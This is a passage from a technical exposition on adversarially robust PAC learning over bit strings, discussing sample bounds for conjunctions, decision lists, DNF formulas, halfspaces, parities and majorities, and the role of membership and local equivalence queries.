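| Monotone 3-decision lists, by resolution | 3,072 | 24,576 |
| 3-decision lists, by induction | about 1.6 million | about 12.7 million |

The resolution figures are higher than the published ones because Gourdeau's thesis calculates with η = 1/(1 + α), where the underlying lemma requires η = 1/(1 + α)^k. The thesis therefore gives degrees that grow only like k² and k³. With the required value, the degrees for monotone lists also grow exponentially in k, though far more slowly than those from the induction.

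Decision trees work much like 1-decision lists. A decision tree tests one bit at each internal node and gives a label at each leaf, so an input reaches a leaf at depth d exactly when it satisfies a conjunction of d conditions. If the ordinary error between two trees with m nodes in total is small enough, they can disagree only at deep leaves, which the adversary can seldom reach. Under the uniform distribution, an ordinary error below both (ε/m)^32 and n^(−8) keeps the robust risk against log₂ n flips below ε.

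Gourdeau points out that nobody knows whether decision trees are PAC-learnable, and the obstacle is computing time. The number of trees with m nodes is at most exponential in m·log n, so by Occam's razor a learner with unlimited time needs only polynomially many examples to find a tree with an error this small. Such a learner can therefore also learn decision trees of polynomial size robustly against log n flips from polynomially many examples.

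### Two functions that no learner can tell apart

In 2021, Gourdeau and colleagues asked whether all efficiently PAC-learnable classes withstand log n flips under the uniform distribution. In 2022, Gourdeau and colleagues shifted the question from classes to algorithms, asking whether every sample-efficient "(potentially proper)" PAC learner is also a sample-efficient log n-robust learner. A proper learner always outputs a hypothesis from the class it is learning. The thesis repeats the 2022 question in its section on open problems but omits "(potentially proper)".

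The wording matters because an improper learner could find the target exactly and then change its output on a few widely scattered inputs. Its ordinary error would stay tiny, but an adversary might reach one of the changed inputs from almost anywhere. The 2021 wording avoids this problem because it is about whether any learner succeeds. No learner succeeds on the following example, so it resolves every version of the question.

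It uses Hamming codes, which can correct single-bit errors. To check whether a 7-bit string is a codeword, we number its positions from 1 to 7 in binary. We then add the numbers of the positions that hold a 1, column by column, writing 0 if a column's total is even and 1 if it is odd. The string is a codeword if the result is 000.

Suppose the 1s are in positions 3 and 5. Their binary numbers are 011 and 101, and the result is 110, which is 6. Flipping bit 6 adds another 110 and makes the result 000. The same method works for every string, so each is either a codeword or one flip away from one. All eight results are equally likely, so one string in eight is a codeword. With 127 positions, the numbers have seven binary digits and only one string in 128 is a codeword, but one flip is still enough to reach a codeword from any other string.

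Placing ten such blocks side by side gives n = 1,270. The class contains two functions. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 when all ten blocks are codewords and 0 otherwise. A random input meets that condition with probability 1/128^10 = 2^(−70), or about one in 10^21. Ordinary learning is trivial because a learner that always outputs 0 needs no data and is almost perfect on either target.

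An adversary with ten flips, just below log₂ 1,270 ≈ 10.3, can turn any input into one on which the two functions disagree, so their robust risk against each other is exactly 1. With fewer than about 8 × 10^20 examples, the sample probably contains no input on which they disagree. By the coin-toss argument, every learner then has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 on one of the two targets.

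The number of examples becomes superpolynomial if the blocks grow longer as their number increases. With r blocks of length 2^r − 1, n = r(2^r − 1) and r is less than log₂ n. An adversary with r flips can still reach a disagreement from every input, but a random input is a disagreement with probability only 2^(−r²). Since r is close to log₂ n, the number of examples needed grows roughly like n^(log₂ n).

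Even smaller budgets can prevent robust learning of such a class. With t blocks, the probability of a disagreement is about (t/n)^t, and the adversary needs at most t flips. If t grows without limit as n increases, however slowly, the inverse of that probability, (n/t)^t, eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. For example, with about log log n blocks, no learner can robustly learn the class from polynomially many examples against log log n flips. This answers the 2021 question by showing that some PAC-learnable classes have a threshold far below log n.

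Under the uniform distribution, however, an ordinary learner can always be made robust to a constant budget ρ. Each input in the error region can be reached from at most as many inputs as a ball of radius ρ contains, so the robust risk is at most the ordinary error times that number. For a fixed ρ, the number is polynomial in n. The learner therefore only needs to reduce its error by this factor, whatever its class and even if it is improper.

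Hamming codes show that this crude bound can be nearly the best possible. The balls of radius 1 around a single block's codewords cover every string exactly once.

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* gives a bound for constant-in-the-ball risk that depends on the class only through its VC dimension. Exact-in-the-ball risk has no such bound, even on uniform data, because the two-function class also has VC dimension 1.

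The example also rules out one approach to proving a general theorem, which Gourdeau considers in the thesis. A classical result bounds the ordinary error between two functions by the sum of the squared differences between their Fourier coefficients, which measure how closely a function matches each parity. Gourdeau found no direct way to extend this to robust risk, because the adversary's choice of input depends on the starting point. For the two functions above, the sum is about 2^(−68) while the robust risk is 1, so a small Fourier difference cannot guarantee a small robust risk for functions in general.

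### DNF formulas

A class of two functions is artificial, but the same idea works inside a well-known class. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is an "or" of terms, each an "and" of variables or their negations. Servedio notes that polynomially many uniform examples are enough to learn DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, although the best time bound he gives is n^(O(log(n/ε))).

Suppose a filter uses n = 1,024 words and the adversary has a budget of ten flips, which equals log₂ n. Choose ten blocks of 15 words each, and let a message be legitimate only if every block is a codeword of the 15-bit Hamming code. A block is not a codeword when at least one of its four binary columns has an odd total. Each column involves eight words, and 128 of the 256 ways to set those words give an odd total. A DNF formula for spam therefore needs 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120 terms, each testing eight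 words.

The formula labels only one in every 16^10 messages, or about 1.1 trillion, as legitimate and the rest as spam. A DNF formula that always outputs 1 agrees with it on all the spam, but ten flips can turn any message into one on which the two formulas disagree. About 760 billion examples are therefore not enough for robust learning.

For larger n, the construction uses about log₂ n blocks, each with length proportional to log n. The number of terms then grows only slightly faster than n, while the number of examples needed grows at least like n^(log log n). Polynomial-size DNF formulas therefore need only polynomially many examples without an adversary, but superpolynomially many against log n flips.

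This is consistent with the theorem about k-decision lists, which holds for a fixed k, because the terms here test more bits as n grows. If we fix k at a power of two, the same blocks give a lower bound for k-decision lists. Each column total of a Hamming code of length 2k − 1 involves k bits, so a k-CNF formula can describe the code. With ρ blocks, a random input consists entirely of codewords with probability 1/(2k)^ρ, and ρ flips are always enough to reach such an input. A learner therefore needs more than about 0.69·(2k)^ρ examples.

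For k = 8 and five flips, the bound is about 727,000, compared with 355 from the general formula for conjunctions. With a budget of log₂ n, it grows like n^(1 + log₂ k), so no single polynomial degree is enough for every k. The bound is still far below the upper bounds in the table, so most of the gap between them remains.

### Halfspaces

The robustness threshold for halfspaces is lower than log n. It could not be higher, because halfspaces include monotone conjunctions. Gourdeau and colleagues called halfspaces perhaps the most natural next step towards answering their question, and the thesis's table of robustness thresholds lists them as "Θ(log(n))?".

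To see this, suppose each word has a whole-number weight. One filter marks a message as spam if its total weight is at least a, and another if it is at least a + 1. They disagree only when the total is exactly a. We need weights for which a random message almost never has this total but a spammer can nearly always produce it with a few flips.

The weights can be based on decimal digits, with 1, 2, ..., 9 for the first digit, 10, 20, ..., 90 for the second, and so on for t digits. Several words share each weight, and a is near the average total. The spammer can then correct the total one digit at a time, starting from the right. To raise the last digit by 3, the spammer adds a word of weight 3 or deletes one of weight 7. Either change may also affect the tens digit, which the spammer corrects next using a word with a weight from the second group. Because several words share each weight, a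 suitable word is almost always available.

After at most t flips, the last t digits are right. The total may still be wrong by a small multiple of 10^t, so the filter includes a supply of words with weight 10^t to let the spammer correct this too.

To get a general bound, we replace base ten with a base B that is a power of two. The weights then include 1, 2, 4 and so on up to B^t/2. The words with these weights can add each amount from 0 to B^t − 1 in exactly one way, so these B^t amounts are equally likely in a random message, whatever other words it contains. At most one of them brings the total to a, so a random message has total a with probability at most 1/B^t.

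Now let B be about ρ, with a number of words proportional to log ρ at each weight. A random total typically differs from the average by B^t times a multiple of √(ρ·log ρ), and the final correction takes at most about that multiple of √(ρ·log ρ) flips. This number is much less than ρ when ρ is large, so the spammer can use half of the budget on digits and still have enough left for the correction. The two filters then disagree on at most about one message in ρ^(ρ/2), but the spammer can make them disagree from almost any starting message.

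For ρ = log₂ n, the number of examples must therefore grow at least as fast as n^(½·log₂ log₂ n), which is faster than any polynomial. The construction uses only about (log n)²·log log n words, so n words are more than enough. By the same calculation, halfspaces need more than polynomially many examples whenever the budget grows faster than log n/log log n, even on uniform data.

Recent papers on halfspaces mostly study other kinds of robustness. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (Chandrasekaran and Klivans, 2025) also uses uniformly distributed bit strings, but its adversary corrupts a fraction of the training examples and labels rather than altering test inputs.

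*Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) studies random bit flips. It shows that after a small amount of random flipping, a low-degree polynomial can approximate any halfspace, which makes efficient learning possible for a wide range of distributions. Random flips are much less dangerous than chosen ones. For example, they would hardly ever produce the exact total a in the digit construction.

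Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, consider a test-time adversary, but they use real-valued inputs and require the classifier's label to stay the same when the input is perturbed. They measure a classifier's boundary volume, the probability that a random input lies within distance r of an input that the classifier labels differently. For a halfspace, this is proportional to r. The usual learning method fits a polynomial to the labels, and the resulting classifier can have a large boundary volume even when its ordinary error is low.

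Their algorithm fits the polynomial under the constraint that small random perturbations seldom change its value much. It then converts the polynomial into a classifier and flips the label of any point whose random neighbours mostly have the other label. The final classifier's error is within O(ε) of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is O(r + ε). The algorithm needs d^(Õ(1/ε²)) examples, where d is the number of real-valued features and Õ hides logarithmic factors. The same method without robustness needs about as many.

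This guarantee doesn't carry over to bit strings. It is informative only when r is well below 1, but flipping a single bit moves an input by a distance of 1. The proof also assumes a log-concave distribution on real-valued inputs, which excludes the uniform distribution on bit strings.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an answer to Gourdeau and colleagues' general question. For halfspaces on uniform bit strings, polynomially many training examples are always enough when the budget is constant, but it is still unclear whether they are enough for budgets between a constant and order log n/log log n. The digit construction needs weights that grow faster than any polynomial in n, so halfspaces with integer weights of at most polynomial size might still be robustly learnable against log n flips from polynomially many examples.

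## For which problems does a larger budget cost nothing?

A learner that has identified the target exactly has zero exact-in-the-ball risk at every budget, so once the sample is large enough to identify the target, a larger budget requires no more data. When elimination is used to identify a conjunction from uniform data, each extra literal doubles the number of examples needed. For parity functions, the number needed doesn't depend on how many variables the function uses.

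### Parities

Two different parities disagree on the inputs that have an odd number of 1s in I, the set of positions that exactly one of them uses. If every bit is fixed except one in I, one of that bit's two values makes the number of 1s in I odd. Under an α-log-Lipschitz distribution, that value has probability at least 1/(1 + α) given the other bits. The parities therefore disagree with probability at least 1/(1 + α), which is 1/2 for uniform data and 1/10 for α = 9.

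Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that a proper learner whose ordinary error is below 1/(1 + α) has already found the target, since every other parity has a higher error. For α = 9, the error must be below 10 per cent. An improper learner must also find the parity closest to its hypothesis, which is the target if the hypothesis has an error below half of 1/(1 + α).

The standard algorithm, which *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* reviews, treats each labelled example as a linear equation modulo 2. With three bits, let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be 1 for the positions the target uses and 0 for the others. The input 110 with label 1 gives a₁ + a₂ = 1, 011 with label 1 gives a₂ + a₃ = 1, and 111 with label 0 gives a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives a₃ = 1, so a₂ = 0 and a₁ = 1. The target is the parity of bits 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination solves such systems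 in about n³ steps.

Under the uniform distribution, n + 10 examples are enough for the algorithm to find the target with probability above 99.9 per cent, whatever the adversary's budget. A wrong parity fits one random example with probability 1/2, and all n + 10 with probability 2^−(n+10). There are fewer than 2^n wrong parities, so the chance that any of them fits the whole sample is below 1 in 1,024.

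For 1,000 bits and ε = δ = 0.05, 1,005 examples are enough. An ordinary learner needs at least 1,000, because with fewer, the equations leave the labels of at least half of all inputs undetermined, and the average error over all possible targets is at least 1/4. An adversary therefore raises the requirement by at most five examples, even if it can change all 1,000 bits. For α = 9, the same argument gives about 6,600 examples for every budget.

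Parities are vulnerable to attack. If the learner outputs the wrong parity, an adversary who can flip one bit can make it disagree with the correct parity from every input, so its robust risk is 1. A larger budget requires no extra data only because such a large error is easy to detect in the training set.

If the learner knows that the target uses at most two of the 1,000 bits, only about 500,000 candidates remain, and 24 uniform examples are enough to identify the right one with 95 per cent probability. For parities of at most k of n bits, *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives a polynomial-time method that needs on the order of n^(1−1/k)·log n examples. The method outputs a parity, so if the error is small enough, that parity is also robust to every budget.

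Gaussian elimination is a fast way to learn a parity, but it needs correct labels, because one wrong label can spoil the whole solution. When labels are wrong at random, the algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* takes 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and as much time. A learner with unlimited time would still need only a number of examples proportional to n, because a wrong parity matches about half of the labels and the right one matches more.

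### Majorities

A majority function outputs 1 when more than half of the bits in a chosen set of odd size are 1. Gourdeau shows that a learner can identify such a function exactly under the uniform distribution by checking each bit separately.

To do this, write every bit and every label as −1 or 1, and average the product of bit and label over the sample. For a bit outside the set, the expected average is 0. For a bit in the set, it is the probability that the other bits in the set split evenly, so that this bit decides the outcome. That probability is 1/2 for a set of three bits and about 0.025 for a set of 999, where each relevant bit matches the label in 51.3 per cent of inputs, compared with 50 per cent for an irrelevant bit. For a set of n bits, the probability is at least √(2/(πn)). One step of Gourdeau's proof overstates the probability (0.56 instead of 0.5 for three bits), but this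 final bound is correct.

Gourdeau estimates each average to within 1/(2√(πn)), which is accurate enough to separate the two kinds of bit. The number of examples needed for one estimate is proportional to one over the square of that distance, which is 4πn. Requiring all n estimates to be accurate at once adds a factor of log(n/δ), which matches the thesis's bound of O(n log(n/δ)). With the constants from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the figure for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 is about 266,000 examples.

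A learner with unlimited time can learn from fewer examples. If two majorities differ, one uses a bit that the other does not, and their averages for that bit differ by at least √(2/(πn)). They must therefore disagree on at least 1/√(2πn) of all inputs, or 1.26 per cent for n = 1,000. With ε set to that figure, the Occam bound gives about 55,000 examples for exact learning, compared with 13,900 for an ordinary error of 5 per cent. Protection against every possible budget thus multiplies the number of examples guaranteed to suffice by about four.

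The method also works if some words count towards spam and others count against it, all with equal weight. But it depends on the threshold being at one half. In a conjunction, a single word affects the outcome only when every other word is present. For a rule of 16 words, that happens in 1 message in 32,768.

The uniform distribution is just as important. Suppose each word appears independently in one message in ten, and a message is spam if it contains at least 11 of 21 listed words. Only about 1 message in 740,000 is spam, but a spammer with nine flips can produce spam from any of the 64 per cent of messages that already contain at least two of the words. Two such rules with separate lists give the same labels to 250,000 examples at least half the time, so that many examples are not enough. For longer lists, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of about 3.6 for each extra flip.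 Gourdeau lists the robustness threshold of majorities as n under the uniform distribution, but under log-Lipschitz distributions in general it can be no higher than log n.

### Redundant inputs

The budget can be harmless even without exact learning. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a construction in which the learner can keep making mistakes without giving the adversary more chances to exploit them.

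We can take any finite class C of functions on n bits, replace each bit with 2k + 1 copies of itself, and define a new target that takes a majority vote within each block before applying the original function. An adversary who flips at most k bits cannot change the majority in any block, so every altered input still decodes to the original n bits. If the hypothesis also decodes by majority, its robust risk equals its ordinary error under both the exact and the constant definitions.

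The number of examples in the Occam bound for C is therefore enough for every k. For conjunctions of 1,000 words with 21 copies of each bit, 13,900 examples are enough against ten flips, whereas even 363,000 uniform examples are too few without the copies.

The input is much longer, however, and ten flips are a tiny share of its 21,000 bits. Error-correcting codes can shorten it. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that BCH codes, a standard family, need only about n + k·log n bits, or about 1,100 here. Their 2021 version uses other codes to withstand flips in a constant fraction of the bits. The target here corrects the errors first, so they don't change its output, whereas the target in the Hamming-code class that no learner could learn robustly tested for codewords.

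The copies help only if the adversary has to change them one by one. Copying a column of the spam filter's data would not help, because deleting "prize" from a message changes every copy at once. Several independent sensors that measure the same quantity come closer to what the construction requires.

### Cheap in examples, expensive in computing time

With one more bit, the same construction shows that robust learning can be computationally hard even when it needs few examples. The idea comes from *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018), which proves a similar result in the statistical query model, where learners see only estimated averages over the data. Gourdeau and colleagues' proof doesn't restrict the learner in this way.

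One construction appends the correct label to every input as its last bit. Ordinary learning is then trivial, because the hypothesis can output that bit. An adversary can defeat this hypothesis by flipping that one bit, so a robust learner has to learn the original function from the other bits.

This can be hard because a fast robust learner would also give us a fast ordinary learner for the original class C. We take labelled examples from C, copy their bits, append their labels and give them to the robust learner. To classify a new input, we copy its bits and set the last bit to 0, since we don't know the label. That string is at most one flip away from the correct encoding, so the robust hypothesis still gives the right answer except with probability ε.

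Some classes probably have no fast learner. Suppose each function in C outputs one bit of a secure cipher, and a secret 256-bit key determines which function is the target. The class has at most 2^256 functions, so about 3,600 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05, but finding a function that fits them would amount to breaking the cipher. The hardness result assumes that such classes exist, which is no stronger than the assumptions behind modern cryptography. The result holds for any k ≥ 1, so a larger budget does not make learning harder.

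### Disagreements that are rare but within reach

A larger budget is costly when two functions can disagree on a set that is too rare to appear in the sample but within reach of most inputs. For a finite class, we can make this precise. Let p be the smallest share of inputs on which two functions in the class disagree, counting only pairs whose exact-in-the-ball risk against each other exceeds ε. By the argument behind the Occam bound, any learner that picks a function in the class that fits

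(1/p)(ln|C| + ln(1/δ))

examples has a robust risk of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. In the other direction, suppose two functions disagree on a share p of inputs and have a robust risk of at least 0.4 against each other. Then about 0.69/p examples are too few for ε = δ = 0.05, because at least half of all samples of that size contain no disagreement.

The budget can affect the number of examples only through p:

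| Class | Data | Smallest exploitable disagreement p |
|---|---|---|
| Parities | α-log-Lipschitz | at least 1/(1 + α) |
| Majorities | uniform | at least 1/√(2πn) |
| Any finite class with 2ρ + 1 copies of each bit | all copies equal | more than ε |
| Monotone conjunctions | uniform | at most 2/4^ρ |

In the first three rows, p has a lower limit that does not depend on ρ. Parities and majorities have no very rare disagreements. With redundant inputs, very rare disagreements can occur, but the adversary cannot reach them. Conjunctions have disagreements that are both rare and reachable, and a larger budget lets the adversary reach rarer ones.

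Concentration of measure alone does not make robust learning require a lot of training data. The general lower bound by Diochnos and colleagues applies only when the class contains pairs of functions whose disagreements range down to an exponentially small share of inputs. Under the uniform distribution, any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so the bound doesn't apply to them, even though the inputs are as concentrated as they are for conjunctions.

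*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) describes a similar pattern in classifiers for real-valued data. A fragile classifier can have many tiny "islands" where its label changes. These are hard to find because they contain so little probability, but an adversary can move an ordinary input into one with a small change. A common remedy, randomised smoothing, removes the islands by replacing the classifier's answer at each point with the majority answer among random points nearby.

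Smoothing helps when the islands are the classifier's mistakes, but under the exact definition they may be part of the target. For example, if a message is spam exactly when it contains all 16 words on a list, the true spam region is an island that contains 1 message in 65,536, and smoothing would erase it. A learner with only random examples cannot tell a real island from a mistaken one until a training example falls inside it.

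## Can a learner that asks questions avoid the cost?

A learner that can ask for labels doesn't have to wait for an informative example. In a membership query, the learner chooses any input and receives its true label. Gourdeau and colleagues describe how a learner can use these queries to identify a monotone conjunction. It starts from the input in which every bit is 1, which satisfies every monotone conjunction. It then sets one bit at a time to 0 and asks for the label. If the label changes, that bit belongs to the conjunction.

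With 1,000 words, this takes 1,000 queries and no random examples. The learner then knows the target exactly, so it is robust to every budget. Binary search is faster for short rules and can find a 16-word rule with about 160 queries.

But each of these queries requires a label for a message that contains nearly every word in the filter's vocabulary. A person cannot sensibly label such a message, just as people could not sensibly label the meaningless images in Lang and Baum's experiments.

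### Labels near the training data

Awasthi and colleagues proposed a compromise called local membership queries, in which the learner may ask only about inputs within distance λ of a training example. With λ = 0 this is ordinary learning from examples, and with λ = n the learner can ask about anything. In one of their examples, a learner predicts a diagnosis from patient records. A real record with one or two entries changed still looks like a patient's record, so a doctor can probably label it.

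For parities, λ = 1 is enough. The learner takes one training example, flips each bit in turn and asks whether the label changes. It finds the target with n queries under any distribution, even one in which two bits are always equal. Awasthi and colleagues note that 1-local queries also allow learning in polynomial time when some labels are randomly wrong.

Queries help less with conjunctions, because the learner must wait for a positive example before it can flip each bit to find the rule. On uniform data with a budget of five flips, about 2.6 million random examples were enough without queries, because the learner needed some 20 positive examples of a 17-word rule. With 1-local queries it needs only one positive example, so about 393,000 random examples and 1,000 queries are enough. That is 85 per cent fewer examples, but the number still grows exponentially with the budget.

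*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* proves that some exponential growth is unavoidable, even on uniform data. The proof uses conjunctions that can require a bit to be 0 as well as 1, such as "contains 'prize' but not 'meeting'". It fixes two separate lists of 2ρ words. Each list has 2^(2ρ) possible rules, one for every way of requiring each word to be present or absent, so there are 2^(4ρ) pairs of rules.

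Any message satisfies exactly one of the possible rules for each list. If its label is 0, only that rule is ruled out on each list, which eliminates at most 2^(2ρ+1) pairs. After 2^ρ random examples and 2^(ρ−1) queries, at least a quarter of the pairs are still consistent with all labels being 0. The two rules in a pair have a robust risk of at least 15/32 against each other, so by the usual coin-toss argument, every learner has an expected robust risk of at least 15/256, or about 6 per cent, on some target.

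The same counting argument gives a stronger bound than the published theorem. Eliminating half of the pairs takes at least 4^ρ/4 labels, whether they come from examples or queries. For eight flips and ε = δ = 0.05, this means that 16,384 labels in total are too few, while the published figures are 256 examples and 128 queries. The lower bound grows by a factor of four per flip, as it did for random examples alone.

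This proof does not use the radius λ, so even a learner that can ask about any message must find the one pattern among 2^(2ρ) that satisfies the rule. Monotone conjunctions are different because the message containing every word always satisfies them. Gourdeau left open whether local queries can avoid the exponential growth in data for that class.

The answer depends on λ. Suppose the learner has 10,000 uniform messages of 1,000 words and may change up to eight words in each. It can rarely produce a message with more than about 580 of the words, and such a message has only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of containing every word on a randomly chosen 16-word list. For λ = n/4, a query can contain about three-quarters of the words, but the number of queries needed still grows by a factor of about 1.8 per flip when ρ is much smaller than n. The message with every word comes within reach of a typical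 training example only when λ is about n/2, and then n queries are enough.

Another way to avoid meaningless inputs is to let the learner choose which real, unlabelled inputs to have labelled. For ordinary error, *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) proves that this brings little advantage for halfspaces unless the pool of inputs is exponentially large. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) notes that for some sets of N points, a learner restricted to the pool needs a number of labels proportional to N, whereas freely chosen queries reduce this to n·log N, up to logarithmic factors in n. Another drawback for robust learning is that the pool contains only inputs the distribution produces. If "prize" and "claim" always appear together, no label from the pool can show which of them makes a message spam.

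### Asking about a whole neighbourhood

In an equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis to an oracle, the theorists' term for whatever answers such queries. The oracle either confirms that the hypothesis matches the target everywhere or gives a counterexample, an input that the hypothesis labels wrongly.

In ordinary learning, random examples can replace this oracle. A hypothesis that correctly labels about 60 fresh random examples probably has an error rate below 5 per cent, and any example it gets wrong is a counterexample. Servedio points out that algorithms using both kinds of query therefore also work with random examples and membership queries. One such algorithm learns DNF formulas without negations.

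Robust learning doesn't allow this substitution. Suppose exactly one possible message is spam, and every training example is the same legitimate message x. If the spam is within three flips of x, an adversary with a budget of 3 can always reach it. To find it by asking for labels, the learner would have to search about 167 million neighbours one at a time. But if the learner could ask whether "always legitimate" is correct everywhere within three flips of x, it would receive the spam as a counterexample.

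*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* introduces this kind of question, called a local equivalence query. The learner submits a hypothesis h and a training point x. The oracle either confirms that h equals the target c throughout the ball of radius λ around x, or returns a point z in the ball where h(z) ≠ c(z).

For the half-trained five-bit filter, a query with λ = 1 at the training message 10101 returns 10100, the spam message without "urgent" that the filter would let through. The learner then drops "urgent" from the filter and has found the target.

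### A radius one flip too short

Such queries can be useless if their radius is even one flip less than the adversary's budget. Suppose the budget is 5, the radius is 4, and every training message is empty. One possible target labels a message spam if it contains the first five words on the filter's list, and the other requires the first six. Within four flips of the empty message, both rules label every message legitimate, so the oracle's responses are the same for both. A spammer with five flips can write a message that contains exactly the first five words, which is spam under the first rule and legitimate under the second.

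Each rule therefore has a robust risk of 1 against the other, and every learner has an expected risk of at least 1/2 on one of them, however many queries it makes. This extends the earlier theorem that distribution-free robust learning is impossible from random examples. The result applies to monotone conjunctions and all larger classes, and to any class in which two functions agree on some ball of radius λ but differ elsewhere. If the ball's centre moves one bit at a time towards a point where the functions disagree, that point eventually lies exactly one flip outside the ball.

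Parities don't meet this condition, because any two of them disagree within one flip of every input. For them, λ = 1 is enough against every budget. The impossibility result also depends on an extreme distribution. On uniform data, a learner without queries can learn conjunctions robustly against a logarithmic budget.

### A radius equal to the budget

When λ = ρ, the learner can check every change the adversary could make to a training example. It queries its training points and corrects the hypothesis after each counterexample, until the adversary can no longer cause an error on any training point. The result is a robust empirical risk minimiser, here with zero robust error on the training set.

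The Occam bound then applies to robust risk as it did to ordinary error, so for a finite class C, the number of random examples that is enough without an adversary is also enough with one. For monotone conjunctions of 1,000 words with ε = δ = 0.05, that number is the baseline of 13,900 for every budget and distribution.

Elimination can find the hypothesis with few queries. Its hypothesis errs in only one direction, so each counterexample removes at least one variable. Removing a variable never creates a new error, so the learner doesn't have to recheck a training point once the oracle has confirmed it. The learner therefore makes at most 14,900 queries, with up to 13,900 confirmations and 1,000 counterexamples. Against an adversary with ten flips, a learner that only sees random examples needs more than 363,000 examples, even on uniform data.

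For other classes, the learner may have to recheck training points, because a correction near one can introduce an error near another. Gourdeau uses online learning to bound the number of queries. In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. If an online algorithm makes at most M mistakes on any sequence, the oracle can return at most M counterexamples. After each one, the learner may have to recheck all m training points, so the number of queries is on the order of m × M.

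An online algorithm called halving predicts the majority vote of all functions in C that fit the labels so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of these functions, so M is at most log₂|C|. The smallest possible M is the Littlestone dimension, which is defined using complete binary trees with an input at each internal node and one branch for each possible label. It is the depth of the deepest such tree in which, for each path from root to leaf, some function in C fits the labels along that path. For monotone conjunctions, M is at most n, and the general bound would be about 13.9 million queries, nearly a thousand times as many as elimination needs.

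The majority vote may not belong to C, and the Occam bound applies only to functions in C. The published proof does not address this, but one more step fixes it. Once the oracle has confirmed the hypothesis at every training point, the learner knows the target's labels throughout the balls around those points. It can then output any function in C that matches these labels, without further queries.

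*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) adds test-time alterations to the online game. The learner must label an altered input and only then sees the original and its label. A quantity similar to the Littlestone dimension again determines which classes are learnable.

### Halfspaces on bits

Local equivalence queries also help with halfspaces, for which a budget of log n defeats any polynomial number of random examples even on uniform data. If the weights are whole numbers and the sum of their absolute values, together with the threshold's, is at most W, an online algorithm called Winnow makes on the order of W²·log n mistakes. Its updates multiply or divide weights instead of adding to them, which suits rules with few relevant bits. The published bounds are on the order of

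(1/ε)(n + min(n, W)·log(W + n) + log(1/δ))

random examples, and W²·log n times as many queries.

The difficult halfspaces built from digits have weights larger than any polynomial in n, so this query bound is not polynomial for them. Halving gives a polynomial bound if computing time doesn't matter. There are at most 2^(n²) halfspaces on n ≥ 2 bits, so the Occam bound requires on the order of n²/ε examples, and halving makes at most n² mistakes. About n⁴/ε queries are therefore enough against any budget and under any distribution.

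### How many queries are unavoidable?

The number of questions a learner needs still depends partly on the class, however well it chooses them. Gourdeau proves a lower bound using a Littlestone tree whose inputs all lie within distance ρ of its root. If the distribution produces only the root, the learner must label the whole tree correctly. The target is a random path, and the oracle returns the first input on the path that the hypothesis labels wrongly. At each level below the root, the hypothesis has an even chance of being wrong, so a tree of depth d leads to (d − 1)/2 counterexamples on average.

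For conjunctions, such a tree has depth at least n once the budget reaches 2, so a learner with 1,000 words needs about 500 queries in the worst case. This lower bound grows with the number of words but hardly changes with the budget.

A larger radius can increase the number of queries a learner needs. Suppose the target copies a single unknown bit of the input and every training input is all zeros. If the learner submits "always 0" with λ = 1, the only possible counterexample has a single 1, in that bit's position, so one query finds the bit. With λ = n, the oracle can return an input with many 1s, which eliminates only about half of the candidates. Finding the bit among 1,000 then takes about ten queries. In other problems a larger radius helps. If the only spam message may be near any of 20 scattered training messages, one global query finds it. With local queries, the learner may have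 to check around all 20.

These worst cases assume that the oracle chooses unhelpful counterexamples. In *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026) study global queries in which swapping the hypothesis and the target would not change how the oracle chooses. Picking a random input on which the two disagree meets this condition, and so does picking the first such input in a fixed list. They prove that under this condition, a learner that submits only functions from a finite class needs, on average, a number of queries proportional to the class's Littlestone dimension. With worst-case counterexamples, the same kind of learner can need n − 1 queries to find one special input among n, although the Littlestone dimension is 1. An attack program that searches by following the hypothesis's scores would generally not meet the condition.

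### Real-valued inputs and limited precision

There are infinitely many halfspaces on real-valued inputs, so the sample bound needs a replacement for ln|C|. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* uses the VC dimension of the robust loss. For each target c and hypothesis h, take the function that outputs 1 on x when c and h disagree somewhere within distance ρ of x. If d_ρ is the VC dimension of the set of all these functions, then

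m ≥ (κ/ε)(d_ρ·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

examples are enough for a robustly consistent learner, where κ is a constant.

This dimension can fall as the budget rises. For bit strings with ρ = n, every ball is the whole input space, so each of these functions is constant and d_ρ is 1. A single training example is then enough, and the learner finds the target entirely through its queries.

For halfspaces in n dimensions with Euclidean distance, the published bound on d_ρ is proportional to n³. It comes from a general method for removing the adversary's n unknown coordinates from a logical formula. A direct calculation gives a bound proportional to n. Whether x is within ρ of a point where c and h disagree depends only on its signed distances from their two boundaries and the angle between those boundaries. A fixed number of polynomial inequalities of fixed degree can express this condition. The bound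 then follows from a 1995 theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum, which the published proof also uses.

The number of queries is a harder problem, because halfspaces on real inputs have infinite Littlestone dimension, even in one dimension. Suppose the target outputs 1 above some threshold between 0 and 1. Whatever the hypothesis predicts at 1/2, the oracle can return 1/2 with the opposite label, then do the same at the midpoint of the remaining interval, and so on forever. Each counterexample takes one more binary digit to write than the last. Gourdeau proves that for any positive budget, some distribution makes even the expected number of queries infinite.

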